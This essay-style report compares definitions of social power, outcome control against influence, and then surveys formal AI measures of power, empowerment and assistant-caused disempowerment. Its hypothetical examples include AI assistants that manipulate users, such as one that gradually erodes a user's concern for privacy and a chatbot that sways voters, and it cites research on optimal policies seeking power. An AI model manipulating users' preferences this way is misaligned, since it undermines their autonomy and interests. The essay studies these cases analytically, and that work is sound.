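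Legitimacy can give someone surprisingly strong influence. Cartwright describes an experiment in which the psychologist Frank wanted to compare ways of overcoming people's resistance to very disagreeable tasks. Students who had agreed to take part gave the experimenter so much authority that they did not resist at all, and Frank had to tell them to resist before he could measure anything.

Emerson holds that dependence covers most of French and Raven's list of the bases of power. This fits a consultant who withholds advice until the client pays. It fits the shop's customers less well, because they would lose little without the model's advice, even though it changes which dishwashers they buy.

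French and Raven expected that changes produced by reward or coercion would last only while A could check on B. They cited a clothes presser in a factory whose colleagues began to pick on her once she worked faster than average. Her output stopped rising, but it rose above its previous peak as soon as she was away from the group. This is a single case, and French and Raven acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested most of their hypotheses.

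Other experiments suggest that information can influence people even if they distrust its source. In research on the "sleeper effect", people heard factual claims from an unreliable source and at first barely changed their opinions. Later, they forgot the source faster than they forgot the claims, and their opinions moved towards the claims. When the experimenters reminded them of the source, their opinions moved back. A customer who dismisses a chatbot's claim today might believe it next month, so an experiment that measures opinions only once could miss some of the influence.

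### What influence costs, and what refusal costs

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining* (1962) that an adequate measure of power must include two costs as well as its effects on behaviour. The *costs* of A's power are what A gives up to acquire or use it. The *strength* of A's power is what B would lose by refusing to do what A wants.

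Suppose two providers each demand sales records from a shop they serve, and each demand raises the chance that the shop hands them over from 10 to 90 per cent. *M* is 0.8 for both. Either shop would lose 0.5 by handing over the records, on the scale used for the outcome matrix. If its provider withdrew good service, the first shop would lose 3 and the second only 1, so the first provider could have demanded far more. A third provider might achieve the same *M* at a much higher cost to itself, by offering a discount that uses up most of its profit on the contract.

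For threats, then, Harsanyi's concept of strength reintroduces what the previous section called dependence. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* lists both of his costs among the things an adequate description of a power relation typically includes. Harsanyi also used game theory to develop a separate measure for cases in which the parties can put pressure on each other.

It is harder to say what someone loses by refusing advice. A customer who ignores the model's recommendation expects to end up with a worse dishwasher only if she believes the model. The provider's threat works because of what the provider can do to the shop, whereas the recommendation works because of what the customer believes, and the model may have given her that belief a minute earlier.

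Sometimes B gives way before A has done anything. Simpson, Farrell and Rothman, in *The Dyadic Power-Social Influence Model*, describe an imaginary couple in which Tara, who has fewer alternatives, has learned to anticipate what Johnny wants and defers to him before he tries to persuade her. Similarly, the shop might avoid criticizing its provider in public because it expects the provider to resent it. Dahl's original formula misses this, because it compares what B does when A acts with what B does when A doesn't, and here A never acts. According to Baldwin, Dahl dealt with the problem in 1976 by redefining influence in terms of A's preferences, after a book by his student Jack Nagel. An investigator would then ask whether the shop would criticize the provider if the provider didn't mind.

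### Agendas and preferences

Cartwright reports that Strodtbeck studied influence within families by giving family members something to disagree about and recording who won. Navaho wives won 46 arguments and their husbands won 34, while Mormon husbands won 42 and their wives won 29. This method can count only disagreements that someone has raised.

Political scientists argued over a similar limitation in the 1960s. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He counted people as influential if they successfully initiated proposals, and found that different people were influential in each field. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that this method overlooked people who could keep a proposal from being considered. They called this the second "face" of power, and later described it as "nondecision-making",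 which limits decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. An assistant that shows a customer three dishwashers out of twenty similarly limits her choice, even if it describes those three fairly.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of a nondecision fails to distinguish covert control from a general bias in how a community works. Suppose leaving the provider never comes up for a decision at the shop. A manager who is friendly with the provider may have suppressed every proposal to leave, which would be an exercise of influence. Or the staff may take the arrangement for granted, which could happen without anyone trying to influence them. Debnam also held that researchers could study nondecisions with the same methods they used for decisions.

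In 1974, Lukes added a third face, which he called a "dimension". Anderson, in *Dimensions of power*, explains it as the way the powerful avoid clashes of interest by shaping what others want. Lukes still maintains, in the introduction to a later edition of *Power* (2021), that the aspects of power hardest to observe need attention. But it is hard to show that B would otherwise have wanted something else. Lukes discussed a study of Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with polluted air. He treated this as domination, assuming that cleaner air would not have led to job losses. Baldwin replies that this assumption is the crucial issue. If cleaner air would have meant losing jobs, the workers may have known what they wanted and accepted the pollution to keep theirs.

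Lukes originally counted something as power only if it harmed B's interests. By 2005 he had dropped this requirement, because teachers and parents can have power over people and use it for their good. He still required power to benefit A. Baldwin thinks this is also a mistake, since it hinders analysis of disastrous uses of power such as Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. Dahl had recommended defining power and interests separately, so that researchers could find out whether a given use of power served anyone's interests.

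Baldwin also argues that Dahl's general concept already covered agendas and preferences, and that Dahl's critics were attacking how he measured power in New Haven rather than the concept itself. Lukes concedes the point about the concept but finds it too broad to guide research. An investigator could in principle apply Dahl's comparison to preferences by comparing what people want if they have used an AI assistant for several years with what people want if they haven't. But if nearly everyone in a country used the same few models, there might be nobody left to compare them with.

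### Pre-emptive power

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, propose a further face of power that they attribute to AI. A system that continuously forecasts what is likely to happen can affect which patients a doctor sees as high-risk or which cases reach the top of an investigator's queue. Tumin and Edelmann call this *anticipatory influence*. It becomes *pre-emptive power* when the system, alone or with human staff, acts on its forecasts, removing some options before anyone makes a visible decision.

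A provider could do this to the shop. Its software might detect that the shop's managers have begun to look at rivals, and automatically offer the managers a discount on a three-year contract before they have discussed moving. The discount is an ordinary reward that keeps an issue off the agenda. The forecast lets the provider time the offer well, and the software could make it to ten thousand shops in the same week.

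Some of Tumin and Edelmann's other examples need not involve influencing anyone. A trading program that rearranges a portfolio in milliseconds, or a car that reroutes itself around traffic, gains an advantage by acting sooner, whether or not it changes what anyone else does. Whether this is power depends on the definition. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* contrasts Dahl's view with one it draws from March's work, in which influence is the ability to restrict the range of possible outcomes. A program that buys the last cheap shares would count as having influence in this second sense, because it restricts what can happen next.

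Calling this a fourth face is also awkward because some scholars already use that term for Michel Foucault's work. Tumin and Edelmann offer a framework for discussion but no new data, so their paper doesn't establish how often AI systems have such effects. They advise looking beyond whoever made the final decision and asking who set the system's objectives, chose its data and fixed the thresholds at which it acts.

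### Does influence come before resources?

Most of the theories above allow that influence can come from controlling something other people want. The psychologist John Turner called this the standard theory and thought it had the order wrong. In *Explaining the nature of power*, he emphasizes group identity, social organization and ideology rather than dependence. In his account, people who see themselves as members of the same group influence one another, this influence gives some of them power, and power lets them gain control of resources.

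Turner's theory has three processes. In persuasion, people come to believe that what someone proposes is right. In authority, they accept that someone is entitled to decide for the group. In coercion, someone makes them act against their will.

Suppose forty online shops form an association with no money or legal powers. Its chair persuades the members that they have a common problem with their provider, and they agree to let her negotiate for them. They start paying fees, and within two years the association has a fund that it can withhold from members who stop cooperating. The chair had influence before the fund existed, but an observer who arrived at this point might conclude that her influence came from the fund.

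Research on minority influence gives Turner some support. David and Turner, in *Self categorization principles underlying majority minority influence*, describe earlier work that treated power and influence as opposed ways of changing behaviour. In that work, power reflects dependence, while influence changes private attitudes. Experiments showed that a minority could shift the majority's judgments to some degree even though it had less power by all the usual criteria. These results show that people can have influence without controlling resources, but they do not show that control of resources generally comes from influence.

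The provider's power over the shop doesn't seem to have begun with a shared identity. The shop rented a model, closed its call centre and then found it hard to leave. A defender of Turner could answer that the provider can end the contract only because its own engineers, the courts and the shop's bank all accept its right to do so. If so, the provider's control over the shop depends partly on people who are not included in a two-party outcome matrix.

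## Where do the two definitions disagree?

The two definitions usually agree. If a provider obtains the shop's sales records by threatening to cut it off, the provider controls an outcome that the shop values and changes what the shop does. The definitions disagree when an actor has only one of these abilities, or when using one changes how we would measure the other. The table applies both definitions to five invented cases.

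| Case | Power as control over valued outcomes | Power as influence |
|---|---|---|
| A provider can close a translator's account and delete her files, but she doesn't know this. | Yes | Yes, though the provider has not used it |
| A chatbot talks a voter into changing his vote. It has nothing to give him or withhold from him. | No | Yes, if someone intended the change |
| A software company changes the rule that orders a hospital's waiting list. A patient waits six months longer for her operation and does nothing differently. | Yes | No |
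| A newspaper drops an article about the company that supplies its AI model. The company never asked it to. | Yes | Yes, if the company would have wanted this |
| An assistant gradually gets its user to stop caring about her privacy. | Yes, but apparently less than before | Yes, if someone intended the change |

The translator keeps ten years of glossaries in her account and has no copy. She would lose them whether or not she has read the terms of service, so not knowing about the risk doesn't make her less dependent, and may make her more so, since a translator who knew would probably make a copy. Her ignorance does protect her from threats for now. *Interdependence*, Pratto's University of Connecticut course notes on Thibaut and Kelley's theory, stresses that people act on the alternatives they believe they have. The provider could change the translator's beliefs with one email, so it has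 influence over her that it has not used.

The voter can close the chatbot and lose nothing, so its operator has no outcome control over him. But if the chatbot could sway enough voters to decide a close election, its operator could choose who governs. That matters to everyone in the country, and few of them could move abroad to escape the result. The operator would therefore have outcome control even over people who had never used the chatbot. The two definitions agree that the operator would have power over the electorate, although they disagree about whether it has power over the single voter.

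Someone who can harm a person can usually threaten her too, so outcome control and influence often go together. The hospital's director could offer to restore the patient's place on the list if she withdrew a complaint. The software company can also make her worse off, but it can't make this depend on anything she does, because it doesn't know who the patients are and can't contact them.

The newspaper withholds the article before the AI company has done anything, much as the shop might avoid criticizing its provider. Baldwin, in *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), finds this kind of anticipation even in ordinary purchases. Buyer and seller can each infer from the market price what the other is likely to accept, so an observer sees little sign of either influencing the other. But the editor may have misjudged the company, whose managers might have been glad to see the article printed. In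 that case the newspaper still depends on the company, but it did not act as the company intended.

### Objections to outcome control

Simon and Oakes's *Beyond dependence* (2006) objects that control over a resource gives power only over people who value it, as the example of the painter who cares little about tenure illustrated, and that what people value depends on who they take themselves to be. Simon and Oakes instead define power as the ability to recruit other people's agency for one's own goals. Overbeck describes this as a constructive force that channels people's energy, in contrast to a coercive one that controls what they get. An AI company whose admirers write free tutorials and defend it online would have this kind of power, even though it has nothing to withhold from most of them.

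Simon and Oakes's alternative is close to influence and works well for the admirers, but it is less convincing as a reason to reject outcome control. An investigator can accept that identity determines what people value and still ask what they would lose, as long as the investigator learns what they value from the people themselves and doesn't assume that everyone wants tenure. Brauer and Bourhis also assign the theories to different levels, the identity theories to relations between groups and the theory of outcome dependency to relations between individuals.

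A related complaint is that defining power in terms of dependence leaves the weaker party with no agency. In her course notes, Pratto calls this a misreading, because someone who depends on another still makes choices. She suspects that the complaint arose from Susan Fiske's shortened 1993 version of the theory, which reduced power to control over another person's outcomes.

Fiske's model also assumed that people with power in an organization don't depend on their subordinates, the same one-sidedness that Overbeck criticizes in laboratory studies. In one experiment that Pratto describes, Anderson and Berdahl let one of two participants decide how to split ten dollars with the other. If that participant behaves selfishly, we can't tell whether she does so because she controls the other's outcome or because the other can do nothing to her in return.

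This is a fault in the experiments, and researchers can correct it without changing the definition. Pratto cites a study by Olekalns and Smith in which participants played a job applicant and an employer. The researchers told them either that there were plenty of other jobs or plenty of other applicants, and both sides could act on this information.

Overbeck also reports a result that is harder for a theory of dependence to explain. In 1972, Kipnis found that people who could reward and punish their subordinates used harsher tactics, and appreciated their subordinates less, than people who had only legitimate authority. The first group may have behaved differently because they had a different kind of power, rather than more power, as a theory of dependence might say. A measure of how much subordinates stand to lose would not show a difference in kind.

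#### Pratto's alternative

Pratto has a more basic objection to any account of power as a relation. She asks whether she has more power than Montezuma, the Aztec ruler. He could hire an army, while she can fly in aeroplanes and listen to Mozart. We can't use a relational theory to compare their power, because the two have no relationship.

Pratto also considers someone who depends entirely on another party that is committed to meeting all of their needs, such as an infant, a very sick person or a country after a disaster. The dependent party cannot leave, which suggests that it has no power. But the carer will not leave either, so by that standard the two are equal, although the carer has far more resources. The dependent party's goals also come first, which in a relationship of domination would be a sign of having more power. Her third puzzle, about freedom, is that if independence gives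 people power, a person with no ties to anyone should be the most powerful, yet that person can't get anything done through others.

Pratto's solution is to define power without reference to another party. People are *empowered* when they can fulfil their goals, which depends on their capacities and their surroundings. A skilled stonemason can't build a wall without stones, or with rocks too heavy to lift. *Constructive power* is whatever allows a party to fulfil its goals, and *destructive power* is whatever prevents this. She thinks well-being provides an absolute standard for judging how much power someone has, because every living thing needs to survive.

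This definition has an advantage for anyone concerned with poverty. If two hungry neighbours depend on each other equally, their relationship is balanced, so outcome control alone would not show that anything was wrong.

But Pratto's concept is a form of *power to*, so it addresses a different question from a theory of *power over*. Two shops might have customer service that works equally well, but one could replace its provider in a day and the other would need a year. Both can meet their goals today, but the second can do so only as long as its provider allows it. A theory of *power over* is meant to identify this difference in dependence, and it doesn't need to rank people who have never met.

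The committed carer is also consistent with the theory, because commitment makes the carer unlikely to withhold help but leaves the infant just as dependent. If a law or contract prevented the carer from withdrawing, the carer would have less outcome control. Similarly, a provider that promises never to cut off a hospital has as much control as before, unless someone can enforce the promise.

#### When the stronger party changes what the weaker one values

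The most serious difficulty for outcome control comes from the user who stops caring about her privacy. The operator of her assistant could publish her conversations, which she would at first have counted as a loss of 6 on the scale used for the shop. After a year in which the assistant keeps suggesting that only people with something to hide worry about privacy, she would count it as a loss of 1. By her own valuation, the operator's power over her has fallen from 6 to 1, although the operator can do exactly what it could before.

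Emerson's theory makes the problem worse because it treats wanting less as a way for the weaker party to restore the balance of power. The calculated balance is the same whether the user decided to care less or the operator talked her into it.

Influence can also increase measured control over valued outcomes. A companion app might gradually persuade someone to prefer its company to that of his friends. At the start he would barely have noticed if the app closed down, but a year later he would be distraught. His current valuation correctly shows that the operator can now hurt him more, but not that the operator made him vulnerable.

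One reply is to use the values people had before the influence began, which would keep the user's loss at 6. But people often have good reasons to change their minds. Someone who learns to love opera from a music teacher would be worse off without opera, and it would be odd to measure that loss by what he thought of opera before his first lesson.

Another possibility is to use the values people would hold if they knew how they had acquired their current ones. The user might start to care about her privacy again if she learned that the operator had designed the assistant to make her stop. This seems closer to what matters, but an investigator would have to guess how she would react or tell her and find out.

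Pratto's standard of well-being helps only with basic needs. Starvation, for example, harms people even if they have been persuaded to accept it. For less basic matters, such as privacy, Pratto judges people's power by their own goals, and the assistant has changed the user's goals. Someone could write a mathematical model in which influence over a user lowers the outcomes she can secure, but they would still have to decide which outcomes count as better for her.

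### Objections to influence

The philosopher Peter Morriss criticized theories that confuse power with its exercise. A bottle of whisky can intoxicate people even if nobody opens it. By the same reasoning, a record of everyone a chatbot has persuaded shows the power its operator has exercised, but the operator may be able to do much more.

This objection doesn't apply to influence as an ability, which is how French and Raven understood power. Dahl, too, wrote of what A *can* get B to do. The problem arises when researchers measure that ability, because to apply Dahl's formula they need either occasions when A has acted or a good reason to predict what would happen if A did.

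Morriss also thought it was a mistake to reduce power to the resources behind it, like saying that whisky's power to intoxicate is simply the alcohol it contains. He called this the *vehicle fallacy*. Dowding, a political theorist, replies that this isn't a fallacy if we measure the resources correctly. For instance, we might learn a good deal about a company's power by considering its chips together with its rivals' chips and its customers' needs. That would be more like estimating dependence than taking an inventory.

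Dowding accepts Morriss's distinction between *ability* and *ableness*, which is what someone can do in their actual circumstances. A provider may have engineers who could insert hidden advertising into a model's answers, but if a regulator tests every version before release, the provider can't do it in practice. The same distinction applies to cutting off customers. On either definition, anyone making a claim about a provider's power needs to state which legal and technical limits they assume.

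The psychologists Magee and Galinsky worry instead that defining power as influence builds the effect into the cause. *Interpersonal Power*, a review for management scholars by Sturm and Antonakis (2015), agrees with them and with the encyclopedia article that influence is an outcome of power. The reasoning is circular if researchers say that a manager persuaded her staff because she had influence over them. But researchers could measure how well a chatbot persuades people about one set of issues and use the result to predict how well it will do on another. This wouldn't be circular, because the prediction could be wrong.

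#### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit's work on freedom seems to present a further problem for defining power as influence. Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Lazar describes the underlying view as a concern with the possibility of arbitrary interference, and not only with actual interference or the risk of it. Someone who looked only for changes in the slave's behaviour might find none and conclude that the master had no power.

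This objection, too, is to actual influence. The master has potential influence today because he could give an order tomorrow and the slave would obey. In a classification published by the campaign group Fair Start Movement (2023), Pettit even appears with Dahl and Lukes among people who understand power as influence over others.

But in some relationships, potential influence is absent too. A government might be able to take away a dissident's pension but unable to stop her from writing against it, whatever it threatened. It would have a great deal of control over her outcomes and no influence over her writing. Most people would still say that she was at its mercy. The waiting-list company also has no influence over the patient, but that is because it can't communicate with her.

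#### Honest information

Suppose a voter believes the polls close at ten, and a chatbot correctly tells him they close at eight. He goes earlier than he planned. If the operator designed the chatbot to help people vote, the operator has changed his beliefs and behaviour in a direction it intended. This is influence, but it seems strange to call it power over him.

Lazar accepts that persuading someone with evidence can be an exercise of power. In one of his examples, Alice wants Bob to reveal his employer's secrets and shows him evidence that this would benefit society. Lazar counts this as an exercise of power, just as he does when she threatens to have Bob's arm broken. He thinks power is everywhere and not necessarily bad, but that any exercise of it raises a presumptive objection, even if it serves a good purpose, because of its effect on freedom, equality or people's ability to govern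 themselves.

It seems excessive to ask for a justification each time somebody gives correct directions. Lazar's argument is more persuasive when one organization decides what very many people read. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people depended on online platforms for reliable health information. The platforms seemed to have good intentions but still had to decide what to show first and what to leave out. Lazar notes that Twitter's change of ownership in 2022 showed how easily such intentions can change. A platform may be honest in each answer and still have power because it decides what all its users see.

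Another response is to count only influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgment. This excludes the polling hours, but investigators then can't say who has power until they agree on what counts as manipulation. *Power and Luck* (2012) raises the general question of whether power can be a purely analytical concept, so that people with opposed moral views could agree on who has it. If we want that kind of agreement, it is better to record all influence and judge separately whether it was honest.

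Even then, as Pratto points out, investigators must know what people would have done otherwise. Experiments can often show this. Some theorists prefer to define domination as getting people to act against their interests, but then someone would have to decide what those interests are, which experiments can't show.

### Both sides cite Thibaut and Kelley

Scholars disagree about which definition Thibaut and Kelley, the founders of interdependence theory, held. Sturm and Antonakis, like Overbeck, place them on the side of outcome control, while Pratto's notes for the University of Connecticut describe their book as a theory of power "meaning influence".

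Both readings have some basis, because the theory covers both fate control and its conversion into influence. Quoting its definition of fate control makes it look like support for defining power as control over outcomes, while describing how a dependent partner gives in makes it look like support for defining power as influence. Citing the theory as an authority therefore doesn't help either side, but its distinction between having fate control and converting it into influence is useful to both.

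### Attempts to combine the definitions

Baldwin tried to unite power with *social exchange*, the idea that people deal with each other by trading benefits, including approval and favours. He imagines a customer who wants a loaf of bread from a shopkeeper. The customer could pull out a gun, beg, offer a million dollars or pay the marked price. All four are attempts to get the shopkeeper to do something he would not otherwise do, so Baldwin concludes that every exchange is a case of power in Dahl's sense.

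Baldwin considers most cases of power to be exchanges too, including some that look like pure coercion. A robber who says "your money or your life" offers to let the victim live in return for the money. People hesitate to call this an exchange, but Baldwin notes that they object less to the word when a doctor tells a patient that he will die within a year unless he can pay for an operation.

This approach also explains why it is misleading to ask whether people act against their will. Baldwin writes that few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but few would refuse a million. Whether they are willing depends on the terms. A changes what B would lose by refusing, so for threats and promises, outcome control and influence are parts of one process.

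Baldwin recognizes that this leaves some cases out. If A secretly turns up the heating in B's room, B may take off his sweater without knowing that A was involved. A has influenced B, but they have not exchanged anything. The waiting list is another exception, because the company's decision neither depends on what the patient does nor changes it. The chatbot's persuasion of the voter is an exercise of power, because Baldwin counts beliefs and attitudes as behaviour, but it isn't an exchange either. The voter changes his mind because he finds an argument convincing, not because he gets something in return.

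Sturm and Antonakis define power between people more broadly, as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others asymmetrically. In their view, control over valued resources is only one possible means. People in a bar may behave differently when a uniformed police officer walks in, and charismatic leaders can inspire followers without offering them anything. If Alice has promised to help Bob and cares too much about her word to break it, Bob has power over Alice.

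Sturm and Antonakis list 23 earlier definitions and find that only three, including Emerson's, contain all the elements of their own (discretion, means and the enforcement of one's will). Their definition covers the translator's provider and the waiting-list company, since each can impose its will on others. It can also cover the chatbot if the operator has a political aim. But the definition is so broad that it doesn't distinguish the person who might lose her files from the one who has heard a good argument.

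Lazar's account is the most useful of the three for AI because he lists the ways power works. He starts from Dahl's definition and says that Alice can affect Bob by making his life better or worse, by changing his options, or by changing what he believes or wants. If she breaks his arm, she has exercised power over him even if she didn't want him to do anything.

Changing someone's options often affects both outcomes and behaviour. When a driver misses a payment on a leased car, software can disable the car until he pays. He loses something he values, can't drive to work, and has a reason to find the money. In its virtual world Horizon, Meta drew a four-foot boundary around each user's figure to stop others from invading their personal space. Meta didn't have to persuade or punish anyone, because the boundary removed the option.

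All five cases in the table count as power on Lazar's account, as long as the effects are large enough and somebody could have acted differently. But with a definition this broad, calling something power gives little information about it. Someone who finds that a company has power over its users would still have to specify whether the company can harm, restrict or persuade them, which brings back the distinction between outcome control and influence.

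Lazar's final definition also requires that A can significantly affect B "but not vice versa". Taken literally, this would mean that evenly matched parties, such as Leopold and Loeb, had no power over each other. Baldwin had already rejected a similar requirement. He thought it would be anomalous to say that nuclear deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union involved no power, when each side was successfully influencing the other.

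According to Baldwin, requiring one side to have more power than the other is also awkward because power has no common unit. If A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard, we may have no way to tell who has more power. Estimating how much each party depends on the other partly solves this problem when both would lose money, but not when one would lose revenue and the other its privacy. It is safer to describe what each party can do to the other and treat asymmetric dependence as one possible finding.

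Even a successful combination of the two definitions might explain less than its author hoped. In *The role of power in social explanation*, Menge argues that a general theory of power would have to identify a stable causal capacity, one that works in many settings without relying on the peculiarities of each. Menge concludes that attempts to base power on force, on resources and on collective acceptance all fail. If Menge is right, "the provider has power over the shop" is a fair summary of their situation, but an explanation of what happens next has to mention the contract, the courts and the year it would take to rebuild the call centre.

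### Which disagreements are verbal?

In 1962 Emerson cited two men who had debated power and authority in a sociology journal. He thought both could be essentially right and still fail to reconcile their points. A simple test for this kind of disagreement is to stop using the word "power" and see what is left to argue about.

In the translator's case, the two sides disagree only about whether to use the word "power". Both can agree that the provider could delete her files, that it hasn't threatened to, and that a threat would probably work. The newspaper case leaves open a factual question about what the AI company would have wanted. The argument about polling hours is also only about the word, unless a law or a company's policy imposes duties on anyone who has "power" over users.

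The two definitions disagree about the voter and the patient, even though the facts of both cases are equally clear. A regulator told to find everyone with power over hospital patients would include the waiting-list company only if it defined power as control over outcomes. If the regulator were concerned with power over individual voters, it would include the chatbot's operator only if it defined power as influence. Rewording the instructions would remove the confusion, but someone would still have to decide whether to investigate these companies.

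People would still disagree about the user who stopped caring about her privacy even if nobody mentioned power. One person might think she has lost something important, and another that she has simply changed her mind. Measuring her present preferences more accurately would not settle this, because they disagree about whether those are the right preferences to measure.

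## How can power be written as a mathematical quantity?

AI researchers who measure power often start from a *Markov decision process*, a model of an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving every state a number. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives after *t* steps is worth γ<sup>*t*</sup> now.

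### Three measures

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. (The lead author is Alexander Turner, a computer scientist, not the psychologist John Turner.) Their measure, which they call POWER, averages over goals that an agent might have. For each possible reward function, they work out the best total reward that an agent starting in state *s* could get. They then take the average:

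POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get from *s*, with later rewards discounted; *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*; and E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

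Suppose the online shop must choose one of *n* customer service systems and keep it forever. We don't know what the shop wants, so we treat the value of each system as a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely and each system's value independent of the others. If the best system is worth *m*, the shop gets *m* in every period from the next one onwards, which adds up to γ*m*/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves *m*, so POWER in this case is the average value of the best of *n* random numbers. The chance that all *n* fall below *x* is *x*<sup>*n*</sup>, so the average of the highest is *n*/(*n* + 1). The shop's POWER is 0.67 with two systems to choose from and 0.75 with three.

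*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures power without reference to the agent's goals. It treats the agent's actions as signals sent and the resulting states as signals received. The agent's empowerment is the *channel capacity*, the largest amount of information its actions could carry about the future state. If each of *n* actions reliably produces a different state, empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. The shop has 1 bit with two systems to choose from and 1.58 bits with three. It has none if it ends up with the same system whatever it does.

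Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure that an AI system could be built to increase, without having to guess what people want. They treat a goal as a set of states that someone might hope to bring about. If *V*(*g*) is the probability that a person would attain goal *g* if she had it, her power is

*W* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *V*(*g*)<sup>ζ</sup>,

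where Σ adds up the terms for all possible goals. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, the same as her empowerment. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes unreliable options count for less. The table compares the three measures, with ζ set to 2, no discounting in Heitzig and Potham's measure, and each single outcome treated as a possible goal.

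| What the person faces | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome, whatever she does | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| A choice of two outcomes | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| A choice of three outcomes | 0.75 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| A choice of two outcomes, but one time in ten she gets the other one | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| A choice of two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |

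The coin tosses show most clearly how the measures differ. By choosing a coin, the person decides which two of the four outcomes remain possible, so her actions carry one bit of information and her empowerment is 1. But she can't guarantee any particular outcome, so Heitzig and Potham's measure gives her no more power than someone with no choice.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people know how to use their options. Someone facing eight unlabelled buttons, each of which reliably does something different, has 3 bits of empowerment. But if she has to press one at random, she attains any given goal only one time in eight, and Heitzig and Potham's measure gives her −3 bits. Their model allows for people who act partly from habit, make mistakes, or misjudge what others will do. It also assumes that people are cautious about the AI system and plan as if it might take the worst action it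 hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption because it gives the system a reason to make commitments that people can plan around, and they don't claim that it is realistic.

POWER depends on which goals we assume are likely. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a third option adds only 0.08 to the POWER of someone who already has two. If each outcome instead has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless, one, two and three options give POWER of about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so each new option adds almost as much as the one before. An extra option therefore adds proportionally more POWER for someone who values few outcomes than for someone who would be fairly content with any of them.

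### From one person to several

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derive much the same formula from a list of requirements, including that reliability counts in a person's favour and that power over unrelated matters adds up. Someone who can choose among four dishwashers and, independently, among eight holidays has 2 + 3 = 5 bits, which is also log<sub>2</sub> of the 32 possible combinations. Heitzig and Potham prove that their requirements determine the measure's form except for its unit and the value of ζ. The proof takes each goal's attainability as given. To calculate attainability, they chose the simplest formula that met a separate set of requirements, a choice they describe as pragmatic.

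They then combine the power of different people into a single score:

*P* = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξ*I*</sup>,

where *I* is each person's power in bits and ξ sets how much inequality matters. If ξ is 1 and two people have 2 bits each, *P* is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the total number of bits is the same, but *P* falls to −0.09. Adding an all-powerful person to the group leaves the score unchanged. An AI system that tried to raise *P* would therefore have little reason to help those who could already do nearly anything. This is a moral choice that Heitzig and Potham built into the formula, and someone who disagreed about inequality could accept their measure of individual power and combine the results differently.

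All of these measures describe *power to*. The shop's score depends on what its actions can bring about, and the provider counts only as part of the shop's surroundings. Even *P* measures how power is spread, not who has power over whom.

To measure the provider's power over the shop, we have to compare the shop's scores with and without the provider. Suppose the shop can choose among three systems with the provider but would have only one if the provider withdrew. Withdrawal would lower the shop's POWER from 0.75 to 0.50 and its empowerment from 1.58 bits to zero. The difference resembles fate control, except that it averages over goals the shop might have. If the shop wanted only the remaining system, it would lose nothing it valued, like the painter who didn't care about tenure.

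We also have to decide what to assume about the provider. Heitzig and Potham score people's power by what the AI system will actually do, so people score highly if the system reliably helps them. Someone who agrees with Pettit about the kindly master would want to know how they would fare if the system stopped helping.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar concept without mathematics. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, deliberately leaving out control over anyone or anything else. In their example, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. They conclude that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, which in this report's terms means that *power to* can fall without any increase in *power over*.

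### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can increase one person's *power to* while reducing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which unintentionally makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. An assistant can move boxes that block the way. The researchers trained it to increase only the user's empowerment. They then compared the bystander's total empowerment over the whole run with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. If it was lower, they counted the bystander as disempowered.

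This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective, even when the layouts stayed the same. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, which suggests that a capable assistant with a suitable objective could help its user while harming others less.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. They call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Suppose that, after discounting, the trained assistant makes ten more trade-offs than the reference assistant, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. Together, these extra trade-offs lower it by at least 2 bits. If the assistant's other actions raise it by at most 1.5 bits, the bystander must lose empowerment overall.

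The experiments use a variant called *effective empowerment*, which is the information that people's actions carry given how they behave, rather than the most that their actions could carry. A bystander who always took the same steps would have an effective empowerment of zero, even if every route were open to her. The measure therefore depends on what people do as well as what they can do. The simulated people also follow fixed strategies, whereas a real colleague who kept losing her meeting room might start booking earlier or complain to the manager.

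### Can we rank options without knowing the goals?

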